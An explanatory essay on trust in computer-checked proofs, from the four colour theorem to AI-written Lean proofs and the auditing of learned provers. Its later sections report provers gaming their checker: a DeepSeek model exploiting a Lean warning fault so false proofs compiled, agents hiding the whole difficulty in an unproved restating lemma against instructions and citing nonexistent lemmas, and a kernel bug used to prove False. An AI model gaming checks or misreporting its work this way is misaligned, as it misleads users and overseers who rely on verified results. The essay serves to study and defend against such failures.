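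The other idea is an unavoidable set, a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them. If every configuration in such a set is reducible, there is no smallest counterexample and the theorem is true. Kempe showed that every map he needed to consider has a country with at most five neighbours. He handled countries with two, three or four neighbours correctly, but his argument for five was wrong, as Percy Heawood noticed 11 years later.

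Later mathematicians therefore looked for an unavoidable set of larger configurations. Heinrich Heesch of Hannover invented a method for this called discharging. It assigns a charge of 6 − k to each country with k neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner, Euler's formula implies the charges add up to 12. In the smallest counterexample every country has at least five neighbours, so only countries with exactly five have a positive charge. Suppose no five-neighbour country touches a country with five or six neighbours, and we move 1/5 of a unit of charge from each five-neighbour country to each of its neighbours.

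- A country with five neighbours starts at 1, gives away 5 × 1/5 and ends at 0.
- A country with six neighbours starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven neighbours starts at −1. To end above 0, it would need at least six five-neighbour countries around it, and two of those would touch, contrary to the supposition.
- A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5. Larger countries end up lower still.

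No country ends with a positive charge, but the charges still add up to 12, which is impossible. So the smallest counterexample must contain a five-neighbour country that touches a country with five or six neighbours. Nobody can show that these two configurations are reducible, so this set doesn't prove the theorem. Appel and Haken needed 487 rules for moving charge, and their set contains 1,482 configurations.

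Showing that a configuration is reducible means going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. The Birkhoff diamond, a small configuration, has a ring of six countries. According to Wilson's history of the problem, this ring has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen of them extend directly to the countries inside, and the other 15 do so after someone swaps two colours in part of the map. A person can check 31 cases, but the largest configurations in the 1976 proof have rings of 14 countries, with 199,291 colourings.

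### What readers could not check

The computer work took 1,200 hours. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for a single difficult configuration by hand would take about five years of full-time work. The journal's referees checked the discharging argument from the authors' notes but used an independent program for the reducibility calculations.

Many mathematicians distrusted the computer's part of the proof, but the known mistakes were mostly in the part that people did by hand. Appel and Haken themselves had worked through about 10,000 cases of discharging. Before they announced the proof, Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 mistakes, mostly typos, in 700 pages. Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, later found an error that Haken needed two weeks to correct.

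In *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) describe trying to read the 1976 proof, soon giving up and writing their own. The hand-checked part worried them more than the computer part, because as far as they knew nobody had independently checked all of it. Their proof, published in full in 1997, follows the same method with 633 configurations and 32 rules. They wrote most of the discharging argument as about 13,000 lines that a computer can check in 20 minutes. Checking reducibility took another three hours, and they did it with two separate programs. They conceded that a program is much harder to verify than a mathematical proof of the same length.

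### What the formalisation removed from the trusted base

Rerunning a program doesn't expose a programmer's mistake, because the mistake produces the same output every time. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier gives this as a reason to prove programs correct instead. In 2000, he proved that part of the code from the simpler proof met its specification, to see how far program verification had come. But that specification might not have been what the written argument required, and only formalising the whole theorem could settle this. Gonthier finished formalising it in Coq (now Rocq) in 2005, though his main aim was to explore what a modern proof assistant could do.

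Gonthier wrote a program inside Coq that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq then ran the program on the configurations, the largest of which each involved about 20 million cases. The table compares how people could establish each part of the theorem.

| Part of the argument | 1976 | 1997 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
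| Every configuration is reducible | Purpose-built programs | Purpose-built programs | Program proved correct in Coq |
| The set is unavoidable | Checking by hand | Mostly a purpose-built program | Coq |
| The programs and the written argument fit together | Human judgement | Human judgement | Coq |

In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier lists what people still have to trust: the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that built Coq. None of these is specific to map colouring, so other users test them constantly. People no longer have to trust programs written specially for this theorem, a person's reading of thousands of cases, or anyone's judgement that the programs and the written argument together prove the theorem. Coq's proof term leaves out the steps of the long calculations, so an independent checker would have to redo those calculations.

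A reader also has to agree that the formal statement expresses the four colour theorem. Gonthier first proved a version about abstract structures called hypermaps, which depended on about 5,000 lines of difficult combinatorics. He then realised that sceptics would have to work through those definitions to check that he had proved the right theorem. So he also proved a version about ordinary regions of the plane, whose statement needs about 40 lines of topology and 100 lines describing the real numbers. A sceptic can read those and ignore the rest of the roughly 60,000 lines.

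### Does a computer proof make mathematics empirical?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four colour theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and see that each step follows.
2. Nobody has surveyed the reducibility part of the 1976 proof, and nobody could.
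3. People believe that part because a computer gave a certain output and they consider computers reliable.
4. Their evidence that computers are reliable comes from physics, engineering and experience. So their knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, like knowledge in the natural sciences.

Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, who is so successful that his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that people who rely on a computer also rely on an authority, although they have good evidence that it is reliable.

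Paul Teller replied in 1980 that reading a proof through is a way of checking it and not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, the computer changed how mathematicians check proofs but not the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that people's trust in their own arithmetic comes from experience too. Appel and Haken made the related practical point that people make so many slips in long, routine calculations that checking a program is probably the better method.

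Detlefsen and Luker give the strongest reply to Tymoczko's claim that something new happened in 1976. Kempe's flawed proof was easy to survey, but mathematicians still accepted it for 11 years. Anyone who believes a theorem because experts have read its proof is relying on experience of how often experts miss mistakes. Tymoczko is right that belief in the four colour theorem is partly empirical, but so is belief in any long proof.

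Gonthier's formalisation replaces trust in a few purpose-built programs with trust in a checker that people use for many other proofs, so there is much more evidence that the checker is reliable. It also removes the need to rely on Simon's authority, because he would have to supply a proof that his colleagues could check with their own software. An empirical element remains, since a processor can still fail.

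### Do proofs need a community of readers?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof by itself does little to make mathematicians confident in a theorem. The author explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If it survives, other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere, which gives them more chances to find a mistake. The paper describes an American and a Japanese group whose results about the same topological object contradicted each other. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider only after a third group confirmed the American result.

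They argued that proofs about programs would never get this treatment, because they are long and tedious, and no one would want to explain one to a colleague or be able to reuse it in another field. People would have to believe such proofs blindly or not at all. Real programs also change constantly and have complicated specifications. The paper concluded that program verification was "bound to fail".

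The journal printed readers' replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). In one of them, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport insisted that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that nobody can settle this by "a general election". He compared programmers who rely on testing to geometers before Euclid, who could only try out a claim on a few diagrams. Commenting later on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport granted that the original paper made some excellent observations. But he thought it had contrasted a sensible-looking approach that ignored verification with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters defended.

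Some of the letters supporting the paper raised problems that verification still has today. Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, wrote that a specification must be machine-readable, which makes it much like another program. A verifier can show that the program and the specification agree, but not that either does what people wanted. Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, had found that mistakes in specifications were the most expensive to fix and that neither tests nor proofs catch them. Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia asked who would verify the verifier.

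The prediction that verification would fail was wrong. People rely on seL4's 200,000 lines of proof although hardly anyone reads them. De Millo and his co-authors assumed that people would have to be convinced of each verification separately, but a shared checker makes this unnecessary. There is still a social process, but it now concerns the checkers and definitions that many proofs share. People write rival checkers for Lean, publish the faults they find and argue over definitions in Mathlib. A new program's specification doesn't automatically get such attention, so Turner's and Hill's objections remain serious.

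The mathematician Ian Stewart, quoted by Wilson, complained that the 1976 proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true, and for that reason called the result "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Checking the proof doesn't address this complaint either.

### A certificate for 200 terabytes of search

Appel and Haken's referees had to repeat the reducibility calculations with their own program. A program can make checking easier by recording the steps of its proof in a certificate that a much simpler program can check. A famous example is the solution to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether you can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

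In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that it is impossible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. It can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The first fact is easy to check, because they could give a colouring that works. The second is much harder, since 7,825 numbers have more than 10²³⁵⁵ colourings. They translated the problem into a logical formula, divided it into about a million cases and ran a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores.

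SAT solvers are complicated programs, and a bug could make one miss a solution. So the solver also recorded every rule that it deduced, which produced a certificate of about 200 terabytes. To check a rule, the checker assumes that the rule is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For example, suppose the next rule is that 7, 9, 12, 16 and 24 are not all red. The checker assumes that they are all red and proceeds as follows:

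1. 9² + 12² = 15², so 15 must be blue.
2. 12² + 16² = 20², so 20 must be blue.
3. 15² + 20² = 25², and 15 and 20 are both blue, so 25 must be red.
4. 7² + 24² = 25², but 7, 24 and 25 are now all red, which is forbidden.

The checker accepts the rule and can use it in later steps. The certificate is complete when the checker reaches a contradiction without assuming anything, because then no colouring exists. The certificate format also allows steps that use symmetry. For instance, the solver can fix the colour of one number, because swapping red and blue throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring.

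Finding useful rules takes a sophisticated search, but this simple procedure is enough to check them. Lean similarly uses tactics to find proofs and a kernel to check them. But the certificate is only about the formula, which could be an incorrect translation of the problem. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later used Coq to prove the translation correct and build a verified checker for the certificate.

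### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In these two proofs, the computer checked an enormous number of cases. Most mathematical proofs depend on concepts instead, and people have to write out much more of the argument to formalise them. Formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result about groups, took six years and about 150,000 lines of Coq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

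Fermat's Last Theorem is a still harder case. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor's help. The published proof has 129 pages and depends on much other research.

In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It was expected to take years, and the plan for its initial phase alone is 86 pages long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had completed a formal proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. It was the largest Lean proof anyone had constructed up to then.

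Claude's first attempts went badly because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating well. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng of Anthropic and Columbia University designed with collaborators. Prove2Me keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others, and the agents use this map to choose what to prove next. The platform stores statements separately from proofs, which speeds up compiling, and describes each theorem in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it. Peng's mathematical guidance consisted of occasional instructions about which topics to tackle first.

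The comparison with the human project needs some care, because Claude built on Mathlib, which people had spent years writing, and followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument. It also produced about six billion tokens of text, and Anthropic doesn't give the cost. Still, Claude took less than two weeks to finish a project that specialists expected to take years.

The result was also unusually easy to verify. Lean accepted the proof, which uses only the three standard axioms, and the comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one already in Mathlib. Written out in full, that statement amounts to this:

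```lean
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : Nat, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Anyone who knows what powers are can compare this with Fermat's claim. The proof uses much harder concepts, many of which Claude had to define. If one of those definitions differs from the usual one, the final theorem still holds, because its statement doesn't mention them. But anyone who wants to use an intermediate theorem in other work has to read the definitions behind it. Everyone also has to trust Lean, and a false "proof" of this same theorem has exposed a fault in it.

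Buzzard judged Claude's proof robust enough for others to build on. He expects such methods to find errors in published mathematics and reduce the work of referees. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports Terence Tao's argument that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them. Anthropic doesn't think that formal proofs should replace explanations that people can understand. Claude's 13-million-line proof makes Fermat's Last Theorem easier to verify, but mathematicians who want to understand the theorem will still read Wiles or one of the simplified accounts.

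## AlphaProof and the auditing of learned provers

Unlike Claude, the general-purpose model that wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a learned prover trained only to find proofs in Lean. It is older than AlphaProof Code, the system DeepMind used on Signal. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof's training in enough detail to show what someone auditing such a system would have to examine.

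### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof's developers treat proving a theorem as a single-player game. The position is Lean's proof state, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. The player loses one point per move, so shorter proofs score higher.

1. A neural network with 3 billion parameters learns from about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics. It then learns from 300,000 examples in Mathlib, each of which pairs a proof state with the tactic a person used there.
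2. People have written far too few Lean problems to practise on, so a version of Google's Gemini model translates about a million problems from ordinary language. It translates them in several different ways, which gives about 80 million formal statements.
3. AlphaProof takes one of these statements and tries either to prove or to disprove it, at random. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search uses both to decide what to try next.
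4. Lean runs each tactic and rejects those that don't work. The attempt ends when AlphaProof has a complete proof or disproof that Lean accepts, or when it runs out of computing time.
5. The network trains on the successful attempts. It becomes more likely to suggest the tactics they used and better at predicting the length of a proof. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat with the improved network.

Failed attempts don't change the network, so Lean's verdict decides what it learns from.

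Many of the 80 million statements differ in meaning from the original problems. In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the translator got 60% right overall but only a third of the combinatorics problems. Mistranslations do little harm in training, because each is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, but they matter a great deal when someone wants the answer to a particular question.

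The tree search has to divide its time between tactics that look good and tactics it has hardly tried. From each proof state it picks the tactic a with the highest score, which, leaving out some settings, is

score(a) = γᵗ⁻¹ + c · P(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here t is the estimated number of steps left, γ is a number below 1, and P(a) is the probability that the network gives to tactic a. The search has tried this tactic n(a) times and made N tries in total across all tactics from this state, and c controls how much it explores. Suppose γ is 0.9, c is 1, and the network gives two tactics a probability of 0.5 each. The first has an estimated 3 steps left and has had 24 tries, so it scores 0.81 + 0.10 = 0.91. The second has an estimated 10 steps left but has had only one try, so it scores 0.39 + 1.25 = 1.64. The search therefore tries the second tactic. If the estimate for that tactic hasn't improved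 after five tries, its score falls below the first tactic's and the search switches back.

Some tactics split a goal into several goals that all need a proof. AlphaProof then favours the one that looks hardest, which avoids wasting time on easy goals when the hard one may be impossible.

### Training on variants of a single problem

If an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem. The network can't learn from failed attempts alone, so Gemini and some simpler programs generate hundreds of thousands of variants, including special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of the network then goes through the same training cycle on these variants. It solves the easier ones first and may learn methods that work on the original.

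Of 258 past olympiad problems, AlphaProof proved 43.7% with 12 hours of search on one of Google's AI chips, and 58.3% with training on variants of each problem, which took about 500 chip-days per problem. At the 2024 olympiad, people translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of them after two to three days of this training on each. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

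### From competition problems to open ones

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a larger system built around AlphaProof. A general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proof and may edit only the marked parts. It writes a proof outline and sends the unproved steps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or nothing for each. Gemini then revises the outline. Ten such agents share their outlines, and a cheaper model ranks the outlines by how promising they look, because Lean can check whether a proof is complete but can't measure how close an incomplete proof is to completion.

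The team ran Nexus on all 353 of Paul Erdős's problems that had Lean statements in a public collection, which *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes. It solved nine. One of them, from 1970, asks for an infinite set in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones, although the set contains at least some fixed multiple of √N of the numbers up to N. Nexus built the set from widely spaced blocks and ruled out the forbidden divisions in two ways:

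- If all three numbers are in one block, they lie between some P and 1.1P. The sum of two of them is therefore about twice the third, so the third can divide it only if it is exactly halfway between them. Nexus chose blocks that contain no three evenly spaced numbers.
- Each block also has its own odd prime. The prime divides every number in that block, while numbers in later blocks leave a remainder of 1. If a sum includes a number from a later block, it leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, so no number in the earlier block can divide it.

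How long a problem has been open is a poor guide to its difficulty. Several mathematicians had made partial progress on this problem, but after the team shared the proof, it emerged that a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would also have worked.

The nine statements come from only seven numbered problems. Two of them are variants of the main question, and the solution to one implies the solution to another.

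Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting the 344 failures. If a failed search cost as much as a successful one, the cost per solution would be about 39 times as high. A much simpler system, in which Gemini just edits the file and reads Lean's error messages, later solved the same nine problems. It cost more on the two hardest and usually less on the others. The team tried it only on problems the full system had solved, so this doesn't show how many of the 353 it would have solved alone.

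General models have since improved enough to compete with specialised provers. On a set of 100 statements that were not open problems, *Formal Conjectures* reports success rates of 48.7% for AlphaProof, 66% for a version of Nexus and 68% for Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean. Early runs of AlphaProof and Nexus solved none of a fixed set of 100 open problems, but 17 of these now count as solved, including three that mathematicians had settled earlier without the organisers knowing.

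Nexus also attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had selected and formalised. Nexus proved 44 of them, counting only proofs whose statements passed a manual review.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Nexus found some valid proofs of statements that were not what people had in mind. Two of the Erdős problems concern the density of a set, which is the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it as N grows. This share may never settle. For numbers whose first digit is 1, it keeps swinging between 1/9 and 5/9, so the set has a lower density of 1/9, an upper density of 5/9 and no "natural" density. Nexus first proved versions of the two problems that used natural density. These proofs exposed the ambiguity, and people amended one problem to specify lower density and the other to specify upper density. Nexus also solved the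 amended versions, which are the ones counted among the nine.

One problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green is whether two families of functions are the same. Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search found a possible counterexample to the complex-valued version. The team stated it in Lean, and Nexus proved that it works.

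For the OEIS conjectures, Tsoukalas and colleagues required Nexus to prove, before attempting a conjecture, that the formal definition of the sequence gives the correct first few terms. This check catches a definition that gives wrong early terms, but not one that fails only on later terms or a conjecture that Gemini has mistranslated.

An audit of the 100 statements used to compare the provers found that 14 were unfaithful. Seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements across the collection. They regularly run AlphaProof on the collection, partly because an unexpected proof or disproof often reveals a mistake in the statement.

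### What auditing a prover could mean

Someone who wants to rely on a learned prover could try to establish that it deserves trust in several ways:

- check every proof it produces
- measure how often it is wrong on a sample of problems
- train it to prove its answers to a verifier that provably rejects wrong ones
- inspect what happens inside the network

Checking every proof is the strongest option, because nobody then has to trust the prover, however bad its record.

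Nexus's failures show why this is valuable. In many unfinished outlines, the agents had moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. They did this even when explicitly told not to. They also cited supposedly established lemmas that turned out not to exist. A reader could easily miss either flaw in an ordinary written proof, but in Lean both leave a `sorry`.

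The check has to cover more than whether the file compiles. AlphaProof's training environment contains a false axiom that lets anyone conclude a statement is true if it leads to a contradiction. The developers use it to turn a goal into its negation when AlphaProof is trying to disprove it. But anyone who could use the axiom freely could also prove 0 = 1. The developers hid it to discourage other uses. More importantly, they run every finished proof through standard Lean and confirm that it depends only on the three standard axioms.

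*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes an online service that applies similar rules. It rejects a proof that contains `sorry`, uses an extra axiom, proves a different statement from the one requested, or includes code marked as unsafe. A proof with any of these problems can still compile.

### The audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, August 2026) showed how much a check weaker than an axiom audit can miss. Vamshi and Yang tested three small provers on four problem sets and first counted a proof as successful if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. They then audited the axioms of every successful proof and rejected any that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands for a missing proof.

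The audit rejected proofs from only one of the provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and only on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from an American university competition. Vamshi and Yang compared independent attempts with a tree search that makes the same number of attempts but directs them toward more promising plans.

| Method and attempts per problem | Accepted at first | Rejected by the audit | Left |
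|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The figure of 19 out of 44 comes from a single run of one model with one method on one benchmark, so it doesn't establish a typical error rate for learned provers. But the false proofs changed the experiment's conclusions. Before the audit, DeepSeek's model with tree search appeared to beat Goedel-Prover, with 44 solutions to 36. Afterwards it had 25, while Goedel-Prover kept all 36. Increasing the number of independent attempts from 32 to 128 seemed to solve five more problems, but four of the five new proofs were false.

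Tree search produced more false proofs in total than independent attempts did, apparently mostly because it found more solutions, both correct and false. At 128 attempts, false proofs made up 43% of the solutions from tree search and 44% of those from independent attempts. Tree search counted false proofs as successes when choosing where to search next, but Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false proofs to it.

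### Why training finds flaws in the checker

The trick behind these proofs was already known. According to Vamshi and Yang, DeepSeek's developers reported in 2025 that the same model had exploited a fault in the interface of Lean 4.9.0. The fault involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a fact that proves the current goal. If `apply?` can't finish the goal, it leaves a gap that should trigger the same warning as `sorry`, but under certain conditions the warning didn't appear. The model produced proofs that combined `apply?` with lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and these proofs compiled as if complete.

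The fault was in how Lean reported the missing part of the proof, and it misled anyone who relied on the warning. The kernel had not accepted a false proof as complete, because Lean still recorded the missing part as an axiom. Vamshi and Yang found that the trick still worked in version 4.15.0.

Training against a checker tends to reward exploiting such a flaw because the network learns from whatever passes. Suppose that on a hard problem one attempt in 100,000 is a valid proof and one in 10,000 is a false proof that passes because of the flaw. In a million attempts, about 10 valid proofs and 100 false ones pass. The network then trains on these 110 proofs, 91% of which are false, and becomes more likely to exploit the flaw again. If a fraction h of attempts are valid proofs and a fraction e are false proofs that pass, false proofs make up e / (e + h) of what the network learns from. This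 share grows on harder problems because h is smaller.

The model can come across the flaw by chance, without intending to cheat or knowing that the flaw exists. Exploiting the flaw can be easier to learn than mathematics, because the same trick may work on many problems, whereas each valid proof needs its own argument.

A checker used in training therefore needs to be stricter than one for honest users, but it also has to be fast because a single training step may produce thousands of proofs. Xin and colleagues prioritized speed, and in a test on 1,000 requests their service typically took about a tenth as long as SafeVerify, the strict checker that Nexus uses, and about a hundredth as long as Lean's comparator. But it skips the replay step, so code that inserts a false theorem directly could get past it. They consider such attacks rare in AI-written proofs. That may be true now, but training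 a network against this check for long enough could produce such attacks and make them common. Developers could reduce the risk by running the fast check on every attempt, then a strict one on the few that pass before the network learns from them.

Developers could also include false statements in the training problems to detect faults. A false statement has no valid proof, so if the checker accepts a proof of one, something is wrong.

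### Why an error rate doesn't transfer

An error rate measures how often a prover has been wrong on a particular kind of problem. If a tester examines 200 randomly chosen proofs and finds no false ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such proofs are false, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no false proofs less than one time in 20. This bound applies only to proofs from the same model about problems from the same source.

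The audit of DeepSeek's model shows that a clean result on one benchmark may not hold on another. With tree search, the model solved about 80% of MiniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and the audit rejected none of those proofs. On PutnamBench, 43% of the model's solutions were false. An auditor who tested only MiniF2F would have had no reason to expect this, and the two physics benchmarks would have been equally reassuring. On one of them, the model tried the suspicious pattern on only one of 200 problems, and the attempt didn't compile.

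A small number of false proofs also matters more on hard problems, because the model solves so few of them. With 128 independent attempts, the model produced false proofs for 1.2% of the PutnamBench problems and valid proofs for 1.5%, so nearly half of its apparent successes were false. People most want to rely on a prover when it solves something that others couldn't, which is also when an average over easier problems is least informative.

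Error rates are still useful for deciding which prover to use and how much to spend on it, and for estimating how often a translator produces an unfaithful statement. But when a proof is available, they are a poor substitute for checking it.

### Models that prove their own answers

Amit and colleagues proposed a method that combines an average success rate with a guarantee about individual answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), they define a self-proving model, which gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is a fixed algorithm that may ask the model questions and use randomness. The definition has two parts:

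- Soundness: for every input, every wrong answer and every possible prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.
- Success: for an input drawn from a given distribution, the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β.

Soundness is a worst-case guarantee about the verifier, so it covers even unusual inputs. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, soundness has to hold against every prover, including a malicious one, whereas the model's ability to convince the verifier is measured over a distribution of inputs. Because this success rate, β, is an average, a model with a β of 99% could fail on every input that a particular user cares about. The user would then see rejections instead of wrong answers.

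Greatest common divisors are a simple example. Given 240 and 46, a model outputs the answer 2 along with the numbers −9 and 47. The verifier checks that 2 divides both inputs and that 240 × (−9) + 46 × 47 = 2. Any number that divides both 240 and 46 must also divide the left side, so it divides 2 and can't be larger than 2. A wrong answer can't pass. For example, 4 fails because it doesn't divide 46, and 1 fails because any sum of multiples of 240 and 46 is even, so no pair of numbers can make the equation hold. Here s is zero, and the user doesn't need to know how the model found its answer.

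When a verifier uses randomness, s is usually small but not zero. The two parts of the definition imply that the model is right on at least β − s of inputs from the distribution, and that at most s/β of the answers that pass are wrong. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) includes tasks for AI agents in which a false claim passes with a probability below 2⁻²³, or about one in 8 million. But a prover that can try a false claim a million times, with new random questions each time, could have up to a 12% chance of getting it through, so anyone who trains a model against such a verifier has to allow for the number of attempts.

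A learned prover that works with Lean nearly fits the definition. Lean corresponds to the verifier, and AlphaProof's 58.3% on past olympiad problems corresponds to β, which would be different for other problems. But the definition requires a proof that no prover can fool the verifier, while Lean's users rely on the consistency of its logic and on a kernel that has had bugs. In the DeepSeek episode, the verifier was in effect a compiler and a scan for missing proofs, and nobody had shown that this combination was sound.

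The method also needs a task for which someone can write a verifier. Theorem proving and arithmetic are suitable, but judging whether a formal statement is faithful is not.

### Looking inside the network

Inspecting the network could warn developers about a flaw that the checker misses, though it can't make a checked proof any more valid. For example, researchers could record the network's internal activity as it writes valid proofs and false ones like DeepSeek's, then train a detector to tell the two apart. If the detector flagged a new proof that had passed every check, people would know to examine it closely.

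AlphaProof already produces one internal number that people can interpret, its estimate of how many steps remain in a proof. If the network predicts a very long proof and the search finishes in three steps, either the search has found a clever shortcut or something is wrong with the statement or the checker. This test takes almost no extra computation. However, it stops working once the network has trained on enough false proofs of the same kind, because the network will then predict that they are short.

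A detector has a similar weakness, since it may recognise only the kinds of false proof in its training data. Developers might also penalise the prover whenever the detector flags a proof. The detector would then become part of the checker, and training would favour false proofs that it misses.

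## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and bugs in proof checkers

A compiler warning failed to catch DeepSeek's false proofs, but an axiom audit exposed them because Lean had recorded the missing part of each proof as an axiom. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-assisted proof that had no missing parts and no added axioms, so an axiom audit could not detect the problem.

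The proof was about the Collatz conjecture. In 1937, Lothar Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), the disproof claimed to prove that some number never reaches 1 but didn't name one. Lean's logic permits proofs of existence without an example, but this one gave readers no number to test, whereas anyone who can do algebra could check the Jacobian counterexample.

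Kumar then found that the same method made Lean accept `False`, which should have no proof. Anything follows from `False`, so his result showed nothing about the Collatz conjecture, which remained open. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier tested lean-zip, reduced the project to a small proof of `False` and reported it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

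### How a type parameter escaped checking

The bug was in the way Lean's kernel handles certain inductive types. An inductive type is one that a user defines by listing the ways to build its values. Here is a harmless example:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree) : Tree
```

Every tree is a node with a list of smaller trees as its children, and the smallest tree has an empty list. `List` is also an inductive type, whose parameter is the type of its items. `Tree` is a nested inductive type because its definition uses `Tree` as the parameter of another inductive type, `List`.

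The kernel must check such definitions because a bad one can lead to a contradiction. To check `Tree`, it makes a temporary copy of `List` in which the items are trees, then examines `Tree` and the copy together. The parameter appears in the copy wherever a list stores an item, so the kernel checks the parameter there.

Some types have a phantom parameter, which doesn't appear in the data they store. Programmers use them as labels. For instance, a type `Length u` might store only a number, while `u` records whether the number is in metres or feet. When the kernel copied such a type, it dropped the phantom parameter from the copy and never checked it. Kumar's proof used an expression that broke Lean's typing rules as the phantom parameter. The rest of the kernel relies on every expression having passed the type check, so one bad expression was enough to derive `False`.

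Lean's front end, which translates what people write into the core language, checks phantom parameters. The exploit bypassed this check by sending the definition straight to the kernel, as any code running inside Lean can do. A mathematician was therefore very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. But the comparator offered no protection when it relied only on the official kernel, according to the release notes from Lean (2026).

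Nanoda did check phantom parameters, but it had an unrelated fault in how it handled projections. A projection takes one field out of a structure, such as the second entry of a pair. It includes the name of the structure's type, which nanoda didn't verify. Kumar's proof exploited both faults with one expression. The official kernel never examined that expression, and nanoda examined it but wrongly accepted it.

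Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's fault, and its developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan reported the kernel bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggests that people were likely to find several such bugs at about the same time because models capable of finding them had recently become available.

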